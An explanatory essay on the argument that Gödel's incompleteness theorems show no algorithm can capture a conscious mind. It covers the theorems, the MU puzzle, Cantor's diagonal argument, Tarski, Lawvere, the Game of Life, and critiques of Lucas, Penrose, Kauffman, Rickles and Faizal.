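# Incompleteness as an argument that no fixed description or algorithm can capture consciousness

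## The argument and the logic it relies on

The incompleteness argument about consciousness is an argument in the philosophy of mind that no algorithm can capture a conscious mind. It opposes computationalism, the thesis that having a mind, including consciousness, consists in running the right computation. Its name comes from two theorems about the limits of proof in formal mathematics, which the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the legitimacy of many of their applications outside the philosophy of mathematics is "much more controversial".

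In its general form the argument does not mention arithmetic at all:

1. No fixed system of interpretation can include all phenomena.
2. An algorithm is a fixed system of interpretation.
3. A conscious mind can step outside any interpretation that it uses.

Conclusion: no algorithm captures a conscious mind.

An interpretation here is a scheme of concepts that someone uses to describe and explain phenomena. Stepping outside a system means reasoning about its rules from a standpoint that those rules do not contain.

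Premises 1 and 2 imply that every algorithm leaves something out. This is compatible with computationalism, because human minds may leave things out too, as they would if they were algorithms. Only premise 3 distinguishes minds from machines. Suppose that some algorithm did capture a mind. The mind's whole way of interpreting the world would then be the algorithm's. By premise 3, the mind could step outside it, but the algorithm could not if it is fixed, as premise 2 claims. The mind and the algorithm would therefore differ, which contradicts the supposition. Premise 1 is needed here only to guarantee that the mind always has something to find when it steps outside.

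The argument depends heavily on the words "any" in premise 3 and "fixed". People can clearly step back from many of their assumptions, but this is equally consistent with a mind that can step outside every interpretation except its own deepest one, and such a mind might still be an algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure stated in full in advance that a Turing machine could carry out, and it may revise its data, its beliefs and even its own code. Only the original statement of the procedure stays fixed, and a defender of the argument has to explain why that also fixes the interpretation.

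### Systems, machines and three meanings of "capture"

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A machine must be able to determine whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows one of the rules, so that it can check any proposed proof. There need not be a mechanical method for determining whether a sentence has a proof.

This machine is the idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936–7. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. The instructions specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. In the 1930s, Gödel, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed an exact definition of computation, and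 the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions match the intuitive idea of a mechanical procedure.

Logicians use "interpretation" more narrowly than the three premises do, to mean an assignment of meanings to symbols. For example, the sign "+" stands for addition only under an interpretation, but the rules for manipulating the sign work without one. A formal system is therefore distinct from its interpretation, whereas premise 2 treats an algorithm as an interpretation.

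A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove a false statement, as long as it does not also prove that statement's negation.

"Capture" can mean three different things. An algorithm might describe a mind completely, reproduce a mind's behaviour by giving the same outputs for the same inputs, or be a mind, in the sense that running it is enough for thought and experience to occur. All three senses appear close together in the literature. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who gave the argument its best-known form, concluded that a machine cannot be "a complete and adequate model of the mind". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes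 him and draws the consequences that no machine could perfectly mimic human cognitive abilities and that the mind is not a Turing machine.

Describing a conscious state or reproducing a person's behaviour is different from having the experience. A complete description of a headache is not itself painful, and a program that gave every answer a person would give might still have no experience. Behaviour is still relevant, because if human minds do something that no algorithm can do, then running an algorithm cannot amount to having a human mind, and computationalism is false. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, places the Gödelian objection among challenges to the thesis that some set of computable input-output mappings suffices for consciousness. However, a machine that matched human behaviour perfectly would defeat an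 argument from behaviour without showing whether it had experiences.

In *Consciousness as a Gödel sentence in the language of science*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggests that science may be unable to complete a theory of consciousness. He offers the comparison with Gödel as an analogy, and remarks that whether the mind is a computer does not really show whether science is complete.

### The MU puzzle

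A toy example shows what reasoning about a system, as opposed to reasoning in it, amounts to. Hofstadter (1994), in *The MU-puzzle*, the opening chapter of his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, introduces a formal system whose only symbols are the letters M, I and U. It has one axiom, the string MI, and four rules for making new strings out of old ones:

- Rule I: if a string ends in I, add a U at the end. MI gives MIU.
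- Rule II: if a string consists of M followed by some string x, write x a second time. MIU gives MIUIU.
- Rule III: replace three consecutive I's by one U. MIIII gives MIU or MUI.
- Rule IV: delete two consecutive U's. MUUUIII gives MUIII.

The rules apply in one direction only. Any string they produce from MI is a theorem of the system, and the puzzle is whether MU is a theorem. Hofstadter derives the string MUIIU as an example. His derivation appears below, with a count of the I's added.

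| Step | String | How obtained | Number of I's | Remainder after division by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MI | axiom | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | MII | Rule II | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | MIIII | Rule II | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | MIIIIU | Rule I | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | MUIU | Rule III | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | MUIUUIU | Rule II | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | MUIIU | Rule IV | 2 | 2 |

The remainder in the last column never reaches 0, however long the derivation. Rules I and IV don't change the number of I's. Rule III lowers it by exactly 3, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Rule II doubles the number of I's, which turns a remainder of 1 into 2 and a remainder of 2 into 1 (since 4 leaves 1). The axiom has one I, so no sequence of these rules can produce a string whose number of I's is divisible by 3. MU contains no I's, and 0 is divisible by 3, so MU is not a theorem.

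This proof is carried out outside the MIU system. The system has only strings of M, I and U and four rules for changing them. It has no symbols for counting or divisibility, and no string in it means that another string is underivable. A person who only applies the rules can produce theorems forever without learning that MU is underivable, and a computer that only generates theorems until it reaches MU will never stop. Hofstadter says that people soon look over the theorems they have produced and ask why MU has not appeared. He calls this jumping out of the system and considers it an inherent property of intelligence.

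The example supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because another computer program could apply the remainder test to any string in an instant. Hofstadter says that a machine can be made wholly unobservant and that a person cannot, but he expressly does not say that every machine is unobservant. He also describes a weak chess program at a Canadian tournament that resigned when it recognised a hopeless position. The program could leave the system if the system is "making moves in a chess game", but not if it is everything the program's author had put into it. Whether something has stepped outside a system depends on where one draws the boundary, and people who compare minds with machines can easily draw it narrowly for the mind and widely for the machine.

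The MU puzzle is also not yet an example of Gödel's result, because MU is a meaningless string, so there is no truth that the system has failed to prove. Gödel's theorems concern systems that contain arithmetic and whose sentences therefore have a meaning.

### The two incompleteness theorems

A system is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. The theorems, in their modern form, are as follows.

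**First incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic or into which Robinson arithmetic can be translated. Then F's language has a sentence such that F proves neither it nor its negation.

**Second incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system that contains somewhat more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, and let Con(F) be a sentence that expresses F's consistency using a standard provability formula. Then F does not prove Con(F).

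Robinson arithmetic is very weak. It has seven axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and it lacks mathematical induction. The usual proofs of the second theorem also need a limited form of induction; primitive recursive arithmetic, a standard system between Robinson arithmetic and full Peano arithmetic, is enough. The theorem is stated for a standard formula because whether F can prove its own consistency depends on how that consistency is expressed. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial provability formula that picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one whenever F is consistent, and F can prove its own consistency when it is expressed with Rosser's formula.

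The theorem needs each of its conditions. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, as are Alfred Tarski's axiomatisation of Euclidean geometry and his theory of the real numbers. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom gives a complete and consistent theory, but it is not a formal system because no machine can determine which sentences are axioms. An inconsistent system is also complete, but its completeness is worthless because it proves every sentence.

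Popular statements tend to drop these conditions. In *Can consciousness be defined or explained within epistemological limits*, a post on an internet physics forum, Canute takes the theorems to show that every systematic explanation of everything must leave out a "meta-system", and adds that many people identify this meta-system with consciousness. Neither theorem shows this. Both are about particular sentences in the language of particular systems, and a sentence is unprovable only relative to a system. Anyone can add the unprovable sentence to F as a new axiom and get a larger system that proves it in one line. The larger system is also a formal system, so by the same theorem it has an undecided sentence of its own. Logicians call such theories essentially incomplete, meaning that no consistent extension makes them complete as long as a machine can still check the proofs.

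### How the proof of the first theorem goes

The first step is to code formulas as numbers, which the MU puzzle can illustrate. If M is written as 3, I as 1 and U as 0, the axiom MI becomes 31 and MU becomes 30. Rule I becomes "if a number ends in 1, you may multiply it by 10", which takes 31 to 310, and the other rules become somewhat longer operations on digits. The claim that MU is not a theorem is now a statement about whole numbers, that no chain of these operations leads from 31 to 30. Peano arithmetic can express and prove this statement, so the reasoning about the MIU system that solves the puzzle can itself be carried out in another formal system.

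Gödel applied the same technique to systems of arithmetic. Every formula of F and every sequence of formulas gets a code number, so every proof has one too. A mechanical procedure can compute the number from the formula or sequence, and another can recover the formula or sequence from the number.

The second step is to define a provability predicate. Because a machine can check proofs in F, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code number of a proof, in F, of the sentence with code number y. For any two given numbers, F proves that the relation holds if it does, and that it fails if it doesn't. Prov(y) is short for "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)", which means that the sentence with code number y has a proof in F.

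Third comes the self-referring sentence. A result known as the diagonal lemma provides, for any formula A(x) with one free variable, a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A(d)", where d is the code number of D itself. The construction of D is mechanical. Take "not Prov(x)" as the formula A(x), and the lemma yields a sentence G, with code number g, such that F proves:

G if and only if not Prov(g).

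The Gödel sentence G of a formal system F is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Writers often paraphrase it as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this paraphrase literally, because the diagonalization lemma shows only that G and the statement that F does not prove G have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

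Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code number, and F could verify that this number codes a proof of G, so F would prove "Prov(g)". But from G and the equivalence above, F would also prove "not Prov(g)", which would make F inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

If F is consistent, then G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number is the code of a proof of G in F, and a consistent F has no such proof.

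Showing that F cannot prove "not G" takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. If F proved "not G", it would prove that some number codes a proof of G. But no such proof exists, and F can prove of each particular number that it does not code one. F could therefore be consistent and still prove a false statement about the existence of a number. Gödel ruled this case out by assumption. Rosser removed the need for that assumption by using a different provability formula, which gives a different sentence that F can neither prove nor refute as long as F is consistent.

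Adding "not G" as an axiom to a consistent F produces a system that is consistent but not sound. No contradiction results, because F does not prove G, but the new axiom is false. For the same reason, F has more than one interpretation in the logician's sense. Under the intended interpretation, its variables range over the ordinary whole numbers and G is true. Under others, they range over the ordinary numbers and additional "infinite" elements, one of which serves as a proof of G, so G is false. No system to which the theorem applies can exclude these unintended interpretations by its axioms. This is a difficulty for anyone who calls a formal system a fixed interpretation, because its rules are fixed but its meanings are not.

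The second theorem comes from carrying out part of the same reasoning inside F. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that its proof essentially involves formalising in the system a proof that if the system is consistent, then G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G in one more step, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent F.

This complicates any quick comparison of minds and machines. F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", but it cannot prove that F is consistent. A person who claims to know that G is true must therefore have some ground for believing that F is consistent.

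### From formal systems to Turing machines

The incompleteness theorems, as stated so far, are about systems of axioms. They bear on an argument about algorithms because a Turing machine can list all the theorems of any formal system. In Hofstadter's chapter, a genie does this for the MIU system. It first applies every possible rule to MI, which gives MIU and MII, then does the same to those, which gives MIIU, MIUIU and MIIII, and so on, so every theorem eventually appears. For any formal system, a Turing machine can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a correct proof, and print the last line of each one that is.

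A machine that can list the theorems of F can't necessarily decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, because a sentence that has not appeared after a million steps may appear at the next one. If F were complete and consistent, one could decide by waiting until either the sentence or its negation appeared, since one of them always would. Turing and Church showed that no such decision method exists for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this gap between sets that a machine can list and sets that a machine can decide as, at a very abstract level, the essence of the first theorem.

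One can also start with a machine and build a formal system from its output. Suppose the machine prints sentences of arithmetic endlessly, by whatever method, and all of them are true. The printed sentences can't themselves serve as the axioms, because there may be no way to tell whether a given sentence will ever be printed. The logician William Craig's solution is to replace the nth printed sentence with an axiom that repeats it n times, joined by "and". To check a candidate axiom, one counts the copies, runs the machine until it has printed that many sentences, and compares the last one with the repeated sentence. Adding the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic gives a formal system whose axioms are all true, so it is sound and therefore consistent. It has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the system does not prove. The machine never prints this sentence, because every sentence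 it prints follows directly from one of the axioms.

So no Turing machine can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. This holds however clever the machine is, and whether or not it works by something like deduction from axioms, because the reasoning assumes only that a machine produced the list and that the list contains no falsehoods. If the machine makes mistakes, the system built from its output may be inconsistent, in which case the incompleteness theorem doesn't apply.

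Gödel's 1931 proof concerns formal systems, and through them machines considered as sources of arithmetical statements. The mathematics alone doesn't extend to brains, although Noema's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* presents Gödel as having disproved the idea that a brain is nothing more than a "squishy Turing machine". That conclusion needs two further claims. The first is about what every machine is, such as Lucas's statement, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes, that a machine is by its essence "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". The second is about what minds can do that no such system can.

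### Lineage

Gödel published the incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Turing published his analysis of computation in 1936–7. The mathematician Roman Kossak recounts that Gödel drew a conclusion about the human mathematical mind in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. Lucas's "Minds, Machines and Gödel" appeared in 1961, and the first edition of Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and recast it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Later informal versions include Hoel's essay, the article in Noema and Canute's forum post.

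## Whether any fixed system of description leaves something out

The argument's first premise is that no fixed system of interpretation can include all phenomena. Its simplest mathematical support is the diagonal argument, which the German mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891, forty years before Gödel's theorems. It is a method for constructing, from a list of descriptions, a property that none of them describes.

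### Cantor's diagonal argument

Suppose a system contains four descriptions, A to D, and there are four objects, numbered 1 to 4. Each description either applies to a given object or does not.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| Description B | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Description C | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Description D | no | yes | no | **no** |
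| New property | no | yes | no | yes |

The diagonal, in bold, reads yes, no, yes, no. Reversing each answer gives the new property in the last row. It differs from A on object 1, from B on object 2, from C on object 3 and from D on object 4, so none of the four descriptions matches it. If we add it to the system as description E and there is a fifth object, the same procedure on the larger table produces another missing property. The procedure also works for infinite tables.

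Cantor's diagonal argument needs a separate object for every description, so it does not work for every table. Four objects have only 2⁴ = 16 possible properties, and a system with sixteen descriptions can include them all. Its table has sixteen rows and four columns, so the diagonal reaches only four rows. An infinite world always has enough objects, because one can number the finite expressions of a language 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pair each with a different object.

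The property missing from the table can still be described in English, as "the opposite of the answer on the diagonal". Cantor's argument shows that every such list omits some property, but not that any single property is missing from every list. Inferring the second claim from the first is like inferring "someone is everyone's mother" from "everyone has a mother". Anyone who claims that consciousness in particular escapes all description therefore needs a separate argument about consciousness. English expressions are also all finitely long, so a shortage of descriptions does not distinguish people from machines.

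### Tarski's theorem and Lawvere's generalisation

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski published a theorem about truth whose proof has the same structure. The rows of the table are now the formulas of arithmetic that make a statement about one number, such as "n is even", numbered from 1. The columns are the numbers, and an entry is "yes" if the formula is true of the number and "no" otherwise. Swapping "yes" and "no" along the diagonal gives a property that a number n has exactly when formula n is not true of n. By Cantor's argument, no formula in the list expresses this property.

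But arithmetic can express "not", and with Gödel's coding it can also express the step from n to the sentence that applies formula n to the number n. If it could also express "true", it could express the missing property by combining these. So arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability in a given formal system, which is why Gödel's sentence is about proof. Since provability is definable and truth is not, the two must differ, so a sound system must leave some truth unproved.

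The same limitation holds for any language that contains this much arithmetic and in which every sentence is either true or false. Set theory, which is a richer language, can define truth for arithmetic but not for set theory itself. The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed in 1975 that a language can contain its own truth predicate if some of its sentences are neither true nor false.

In 1969 the American mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a general theorem of which Cantor's and Tarski's results are special cases. In its simplest form, it concerns a table whose rows and columns are both labeled by the members of a set A and whose entries come from a set Y. Write f(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. If every function from A to Y appears as a row, then every function t from Y to itself has a fixed point, a value y such that t(y) = y.

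To prove this for any t, let g(x) = t(f(x, x)), which is the diagonal with t applied to each entry. By assumption, g is some row a, so f(a, x) = t(f(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives f(a, a) = t(f(a, a)), so f(a, a) is a fixed point of t.

Swapping yes and no has no fixed point, so no table of this kind with yes-or-no entries contains every possible row, which is Cantor's result. In Lawvere's own, more abstract version, "every function" can mean every function of a restricted kind, such as those that the formulas of arithmetic can express. This is how it covers Tarski's theorem.

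Lawvere's theorem also shows that a diagonal argument fails when the operation it uses has a fixed point. In Kripke's languages, negation has a fixed point because negating a sentence that is neither true nor false gives another sentence that is neither. The argument fails in a similar way for general-purpose programming languages. If all the programs in such a language are numbered, the procedure "run program n on the input n and add 1 to the result" is itself a program, with some number d. On the input d, it would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns, so it never returns anything, and there is no contradiction. A single fixed programming language includes every computable procedure, so "every fixed system leaves something out" is not a theorem in this general form.

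### Events, questions and concepts

Complete theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone and elementary geometry, are another kind of counterexample. Each has an algorithm that determines whether any given sentence is true. The algorithms work by removing phrases such as "there is a number x". In addition-only arithmetic, "there is a number x such that x + x = y" is equivalent to "y is even". Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that one can always replace such phrases with simple tests of equality, order and divisibility, until only a calculation is left. Tarski did the same for geometry, after translating statements about points into statements about real numbers. His method replaces "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0", for example, with "b² − 4c is at least 0".

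These theories can settle every question in their languages because the languages are limited in what they can express. Addition-only arithmetic cannot define multiplication or "prime number", and elementary geometry cannot define "whole number". Questions about primes cannot be stated in the language of addition-only arithmetic, so they don't count as questions it leaves unanswered.

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which is played on an endless grid of squares. Each square is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a living square stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid.

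Yet some patterns on the grid can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. An algorithm that determined for every pattern whether it ever stabilises would also determine for every Turing machine whether it ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this second problem, called the halting problem. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) notes that running a Turing machine can detect halting but cannot decide that the machine will never halt. The same limit applies to running a pattern to see whether it stabilises.

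The rules also have no term for gliders, which are groups of five living squares that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. People who watch the game find the concept almost indispensable, but the rules still determine each step of every glider's movement.

So the premise that a fixed system cannot "include" all phenomena could mean any of three things:

- some event falls outside the system's rules;
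- the system leaves some question in its own language unanswered;
- its language cannot express some concept.

The claim about concepts holds most widely. Cantor's argument shows that it is true of every language with finite expressions that describes an infinite world. The claim about questions is true of consistent formal systems that contain enough arithmetic, but false of addition-only arithmetic and elementary geometry. None of these theorems supports the claim about events, and the Game of Life is a counterexample to it as a general principle.

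"Phenomena" most naturally means events. If the brain followed computable laws, a program that applied those laws could correctly simulate every event in the brain, even if it had no concept of a belief or a headache and couldn't answer every general question about what brains would do in the long run. Incompleteness, in any of the three senses, doesn't settle whether such a program would have experiences.

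### The uses of a screwdriver

Several authors have tried to extend the premise from mathematics to nature. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their case on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an environment offers an organism with particular goals and abilities. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They argue that the number of its uses is indefinite, meaning that nobody can know them all in advance, and that one use cannot be deduced from another. For example, nobody can deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that its corners can crack coconuts.

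They argue that an algorithm needs a predefined ontology, an inventory of the kinds of things, properties and relations it will deal with. It can combine these in new ways but cannot go beyond them. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block. By moving at random, it may detect that the block is hard and sharp, but it has no way to determine that this matters and that "move to the left" does not. They conclude that organisms can do things no Turing machine can. They call a related result by the biologist Robert Rosen an incompleteness argument like Gödel's, because one can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed, but the extended model will still miss others.

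The fact that one use of an object does not follow from another proves little, because a use can be deduced from the object's physical properties instead. Roli and his co-authors accept that a program could work out that the block can break coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They reply that the use would not then be new, because it was already implicit in the program's ontology. But a sufficiently general physical description would implicitly contain every use in the same sense. Their argument works only if no description is that general, and examples of surprising uses do not establish this.

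A program also doesn't need a list of uses, just as a short rule can cover all the even numbers even though nobody can write them all down. *Robot tool use* (2023), a survey of robotics research, describes a model in which an affordance is a relation between an object, an action and an effect. A robot with such a model could predict what an action would do with an unfamiliar object, but it would still have to work out which effects were worth predicting.

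Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, point out that nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* (2023) qualifies their example by noting that a tool's uses depend on social practices and on the other useful things around it. The screwdriver acquires new uses partly because other things change, so even if a description of the screwdriver alone fails, it does not follow that a description of the whole situation would fail.

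Kauffman and Roli also claim that set theory cannot apply to the uses of objects. One of its axioms, extensionality, states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. They argue that the axiom fails because nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. This is a mistake, because the axiom does not require anyone to know what the members are. Mathematicians do not know whether any odd perfect numbers exist, so they do not know whether the set of odd perfect numbers is identical to the empty set, but it is still a set. Kauffman and Roli describe their case in *A third transition in science?* (2023) as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration".

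Kauffman and Roli narrow their claim further when they answer an objection based on the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. They reply that they mean it is impossible for humans, who cannot even know which functional features will be relevant. That limits which concepts people can state in advance, but physical laws might still determine every event. Elsewhere in the paper they do deny that evolution could be a trajectory in a physical space of states, because natural selection acts on whole organisms and thereby on their parts. But the fact that hearts evolved by natural selection does not show that any particle in a heart departs from the laws of physics.

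Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, makes the question precise for a system with a fixed set of microscopic states. A macroscopic description groups together the states that it does not distinguish, as "temperature" groups together countless arrangements of molecules. Palessandro asks whether a complete vocabulary of such groupings can exist in advance, and whether anyone can determine which of them will become relevant. For a finite, deterministic system, both are possible in principle. There are only finitely many groupings, and the system must eventually repeat itself, so an exhaustive search can settle both questions, however long it takes.

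In a system with infinitely many states, by contrast, no procedure can list every possible grouping of the states, but Palessandro cautions that arbitrary groupings generally do not correspond to physically meaningful variables. Palessandro therefore takes a restricted prediction problem and constructs a system whose complete vocabulary is known and whose macroscopic description at any finite time is computable. Even so, no algorithm can determine for every variable whether it will ever matter, because that is equivalent to the halting problem. As in the Game of Life, the rules still cover every event, and the unanswerable questions are about an endless future.

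*Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability* (2011) shows that an algorithm can decide whether any given population state will ever occur if and only if evolution is "progressive" in a defined sense. Similarly, if a process prints an endless series of numbers in increasing order, one can find out whether 50 will ever appear by waiting for 50 or a larger number, but if the order is arbitrary, waiting may never settle it.

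Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable, which requires the claim about events. They support only a weaker claim about concepts, that people cannot state in advance every concept they will later find useful. Software with the same limitation would be no less capable than people in this respect.

### Theories that include their own observers

In *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles accepts that people can go on "jootsing" (Hofstadter's acronym for jumping out of the system) endlessly, but argues that there is one system they cannot leave. A theory of everything must include the person who knows it. Knowing is a relation between a knower and something known, so when people try to know themselves, they must make themselves the object. This splits off a new subject, which does the knowing and is not part of what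 is known. Stepping back again would make that subject an object too, but would split off yet another subject. Rickles compares this to an eye, which can see itself only in reflections.

He distinguishes two responses to the limit. One is to keep moving to larger theories, each of which includes the last, and regard knowledge as "incomplete but decidable". The other is to accept a closed loop in which all knowledge is relative, and regard it as "complete, but undecidable". In logic, a consistent formal system that is complete is always decidable, so he is using these words in a different sense, and the resemblance to Gödel is looser than they suggest.

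Rickles needs the claim about questions, restricted to theories that include their observers, because he says that some truths about the whole must remain unknown. He supports it with the idea that knowing always separates the knower from the known. If this idea is granted in full, his conclusion follows almost immediately, but a critic would dispute it. A description can include the thing that produces it. Programmers routinely write programs that print their own complete text, for example. Rickles could reply that printing a description of oneself is not knowing oneself. His conclusion would then depend on what knowledge is, and no result about formal systems would establish it.

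If Rickles is right, his conclusion is also a problem for the incompleteness argument. Premise 3 requires minds to be able to step outside any interpretation they use, but Rickles holds that there is one standpoint they never leave. He says the limit would apply even to God, and he explicitly rejects Lucas's claim that a conscious being can consider itself as a whole.

### Undecidability and a theory of everything

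Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw the most sweeping conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, where they argue that a purely algorithmic theory of everything is impossible and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They represent a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a language for quantum states, fields and curvature, a set of axioms, and algorithmic rules of inference. They require the system to be consistent and able to express arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then implies that the language contains true sentences the system cannot prove.

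The next step is much less secure. Faizal and his co-authors state, but do not derive, that these unprovable sentences "correspond to empirically meaningful facts", such as the exact microscopic states of black holes. They define a sentence as true if it holds in the natural numbers, so the unprovable truths that Gödel's theorem guarantees are about numbers. According to *What Syntax Cannot See* (2026), a preprint on the limits of physical theories, applying Gödel's theorem literally to physics would require encoding statements about numbers as statements about a family of physical configurations. The preprint does not attempt this.

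The Game of Life shows that such an encoding is possible in at least one simple world. For any sound formal system that can describe the game, there is a pattern that never stabilises, but the system cannot prove this. Otherwise one could decide whether any pattern stabilises by running it while searching for a proof that it never does, and no algorithm can decide this for every pattern. An unprovable sentence can therefore be about living and dead squares as well as about numbers. But the sentence concerns what the pattern does for ever, and anyone can calculate the state of the grid at any particular step.

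Faizal and his co-authors cite several real results of this sort from physics. No general algorithm can decide whether a quantum system with only local interactions has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, or whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. These results support the claim about questions, but ruling out a simulation requires the claim about events.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, makes this criticism directly, using the Game of Life. A computer can apply the game's rules to get the next state without settling the undecidable questions about the game. A simulation of the universe would fail only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving such a question. That would be hypercomputation, a physical process that computes something no Turing machine can, and Redden notes that nobody has shown any proposed example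 to be physically realisable. His comment is a short personal research project, but its distinction between running rules and deciding questions about them is correct. It shows that incompleteness gives no reason to think physics is uncomputable, though it does not prove that physics is computable.

Faizal and his co-authors also misstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Chaitin showed that a sound formal system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity is greater than a certain bound. Faizal and his co-authors say instead that a formal system cannot decide any sentence whose own complexity exceeds a certain bound. This is false, because if n is an enormously long random number, the sentence "n = n" is very complex but easy to prove.

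To remedy the incompleteness, they add a truth predicate whose axioms no machine can list, and call the result a "Meta-Theory of Everything". They then say that this theory produces the universe, so no algorithm can reproduce the universe. But the theory is non-algorithmic because they added that predicate. They also rely on Lucas and Penrose for the claim that human understanding reaches truths that formal proof cannot, so their paper cannot independently support an argument that minds are not algorithms.

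The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén had already objected to this style of reasoning in his book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). He points out that the theorem guarantees an undecided statement only in the arithmetical part of a formal system. A formal theory of physics would probably contain arithmetic and so be incomplete in that part, but the theorem does not settle whether it would be complete as a description of the physical world. Franzén's objection applies directly to Faizal and his co-authors. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman specify no formal system whose unprovable sentences are about affordances, and Rickles specifies none for his theory of the whole, so Gödel's theorem can only be an analogy in their arguments. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Rickles quotes, is more careful and says only that he hopes the physical world is as inexhaustible as mathematics.

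The arithmetical part includes every statement that can be translated into one about numbers. Statements about the eventual fate of a pattern in the Game of Life are examples, and if brains can carry out arbitrary computations given unlimited time and memory, so are some statements about brains. No algorithm could then answer every question about what such an idealised brain would eventually do, even if one algorithm correctly calculated each step.

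## Whether an algorithm is a fixed interpretation

The argument's second premise is that an algorithm is a fixed system of interpretation. Lucas (1961) defends a version of it in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. He argues that a machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only a definite number of types of operation and initial assumptions. Someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the types of operation as rules of inference. Every run of the machine would then correspond to a proof, and anything the machine can "produce as being true" would be a theorem. Lucas thinks adding a randomising device makes no difference, because it could only choose between operations that the rules already allow.

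This shows that the machine's rules are fixed, but rules are not an interpretation. For example, the instructions of a program that finds the shortest route between two places don't fix what its symbols mean, since the same instructions could find the shortest path through a network of water pipes. They don't fix the program's theory of the world either, since a new map with different road closures changes which routes it recommends. Premise 2 requires the meanings or the theory to be fixed, so fixed instructions are not enough to establish it.

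### Fixed rules and unfixed meanings

Arithmetic provides an exact example of how meaning can vary while the rules stay the same. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so adding the false statement "not Con(PA)" as an axiom causes no contradiction. Gödel had shown in his 1929 doctoral dissertation that every consistent theory of this type has a model, a collection of objects and operations that makes all its axioms true.

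A model of this theory has additional "infinite" elements after the ordinary numbers, like the interpretations in which a Gödel sentence is false. One of these elements, d, satisfies the formula "x is the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". It has a successor d + 1 and a predecessor d − 1, but counting down from d never reaches an ordinary number. The "proof" that d codes is infinitely long, so nobody could write it out or check it.

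Suppose that a computer prints the theorems of PA one after another. A reader could take them to be about the ordinary numbers or about the elements of this model, and every printed line would be true either way. Con(PA) is true on the first reading and false on the second, but the computer never prints that sentence or its negation. No step of the program favours one reading over the other.

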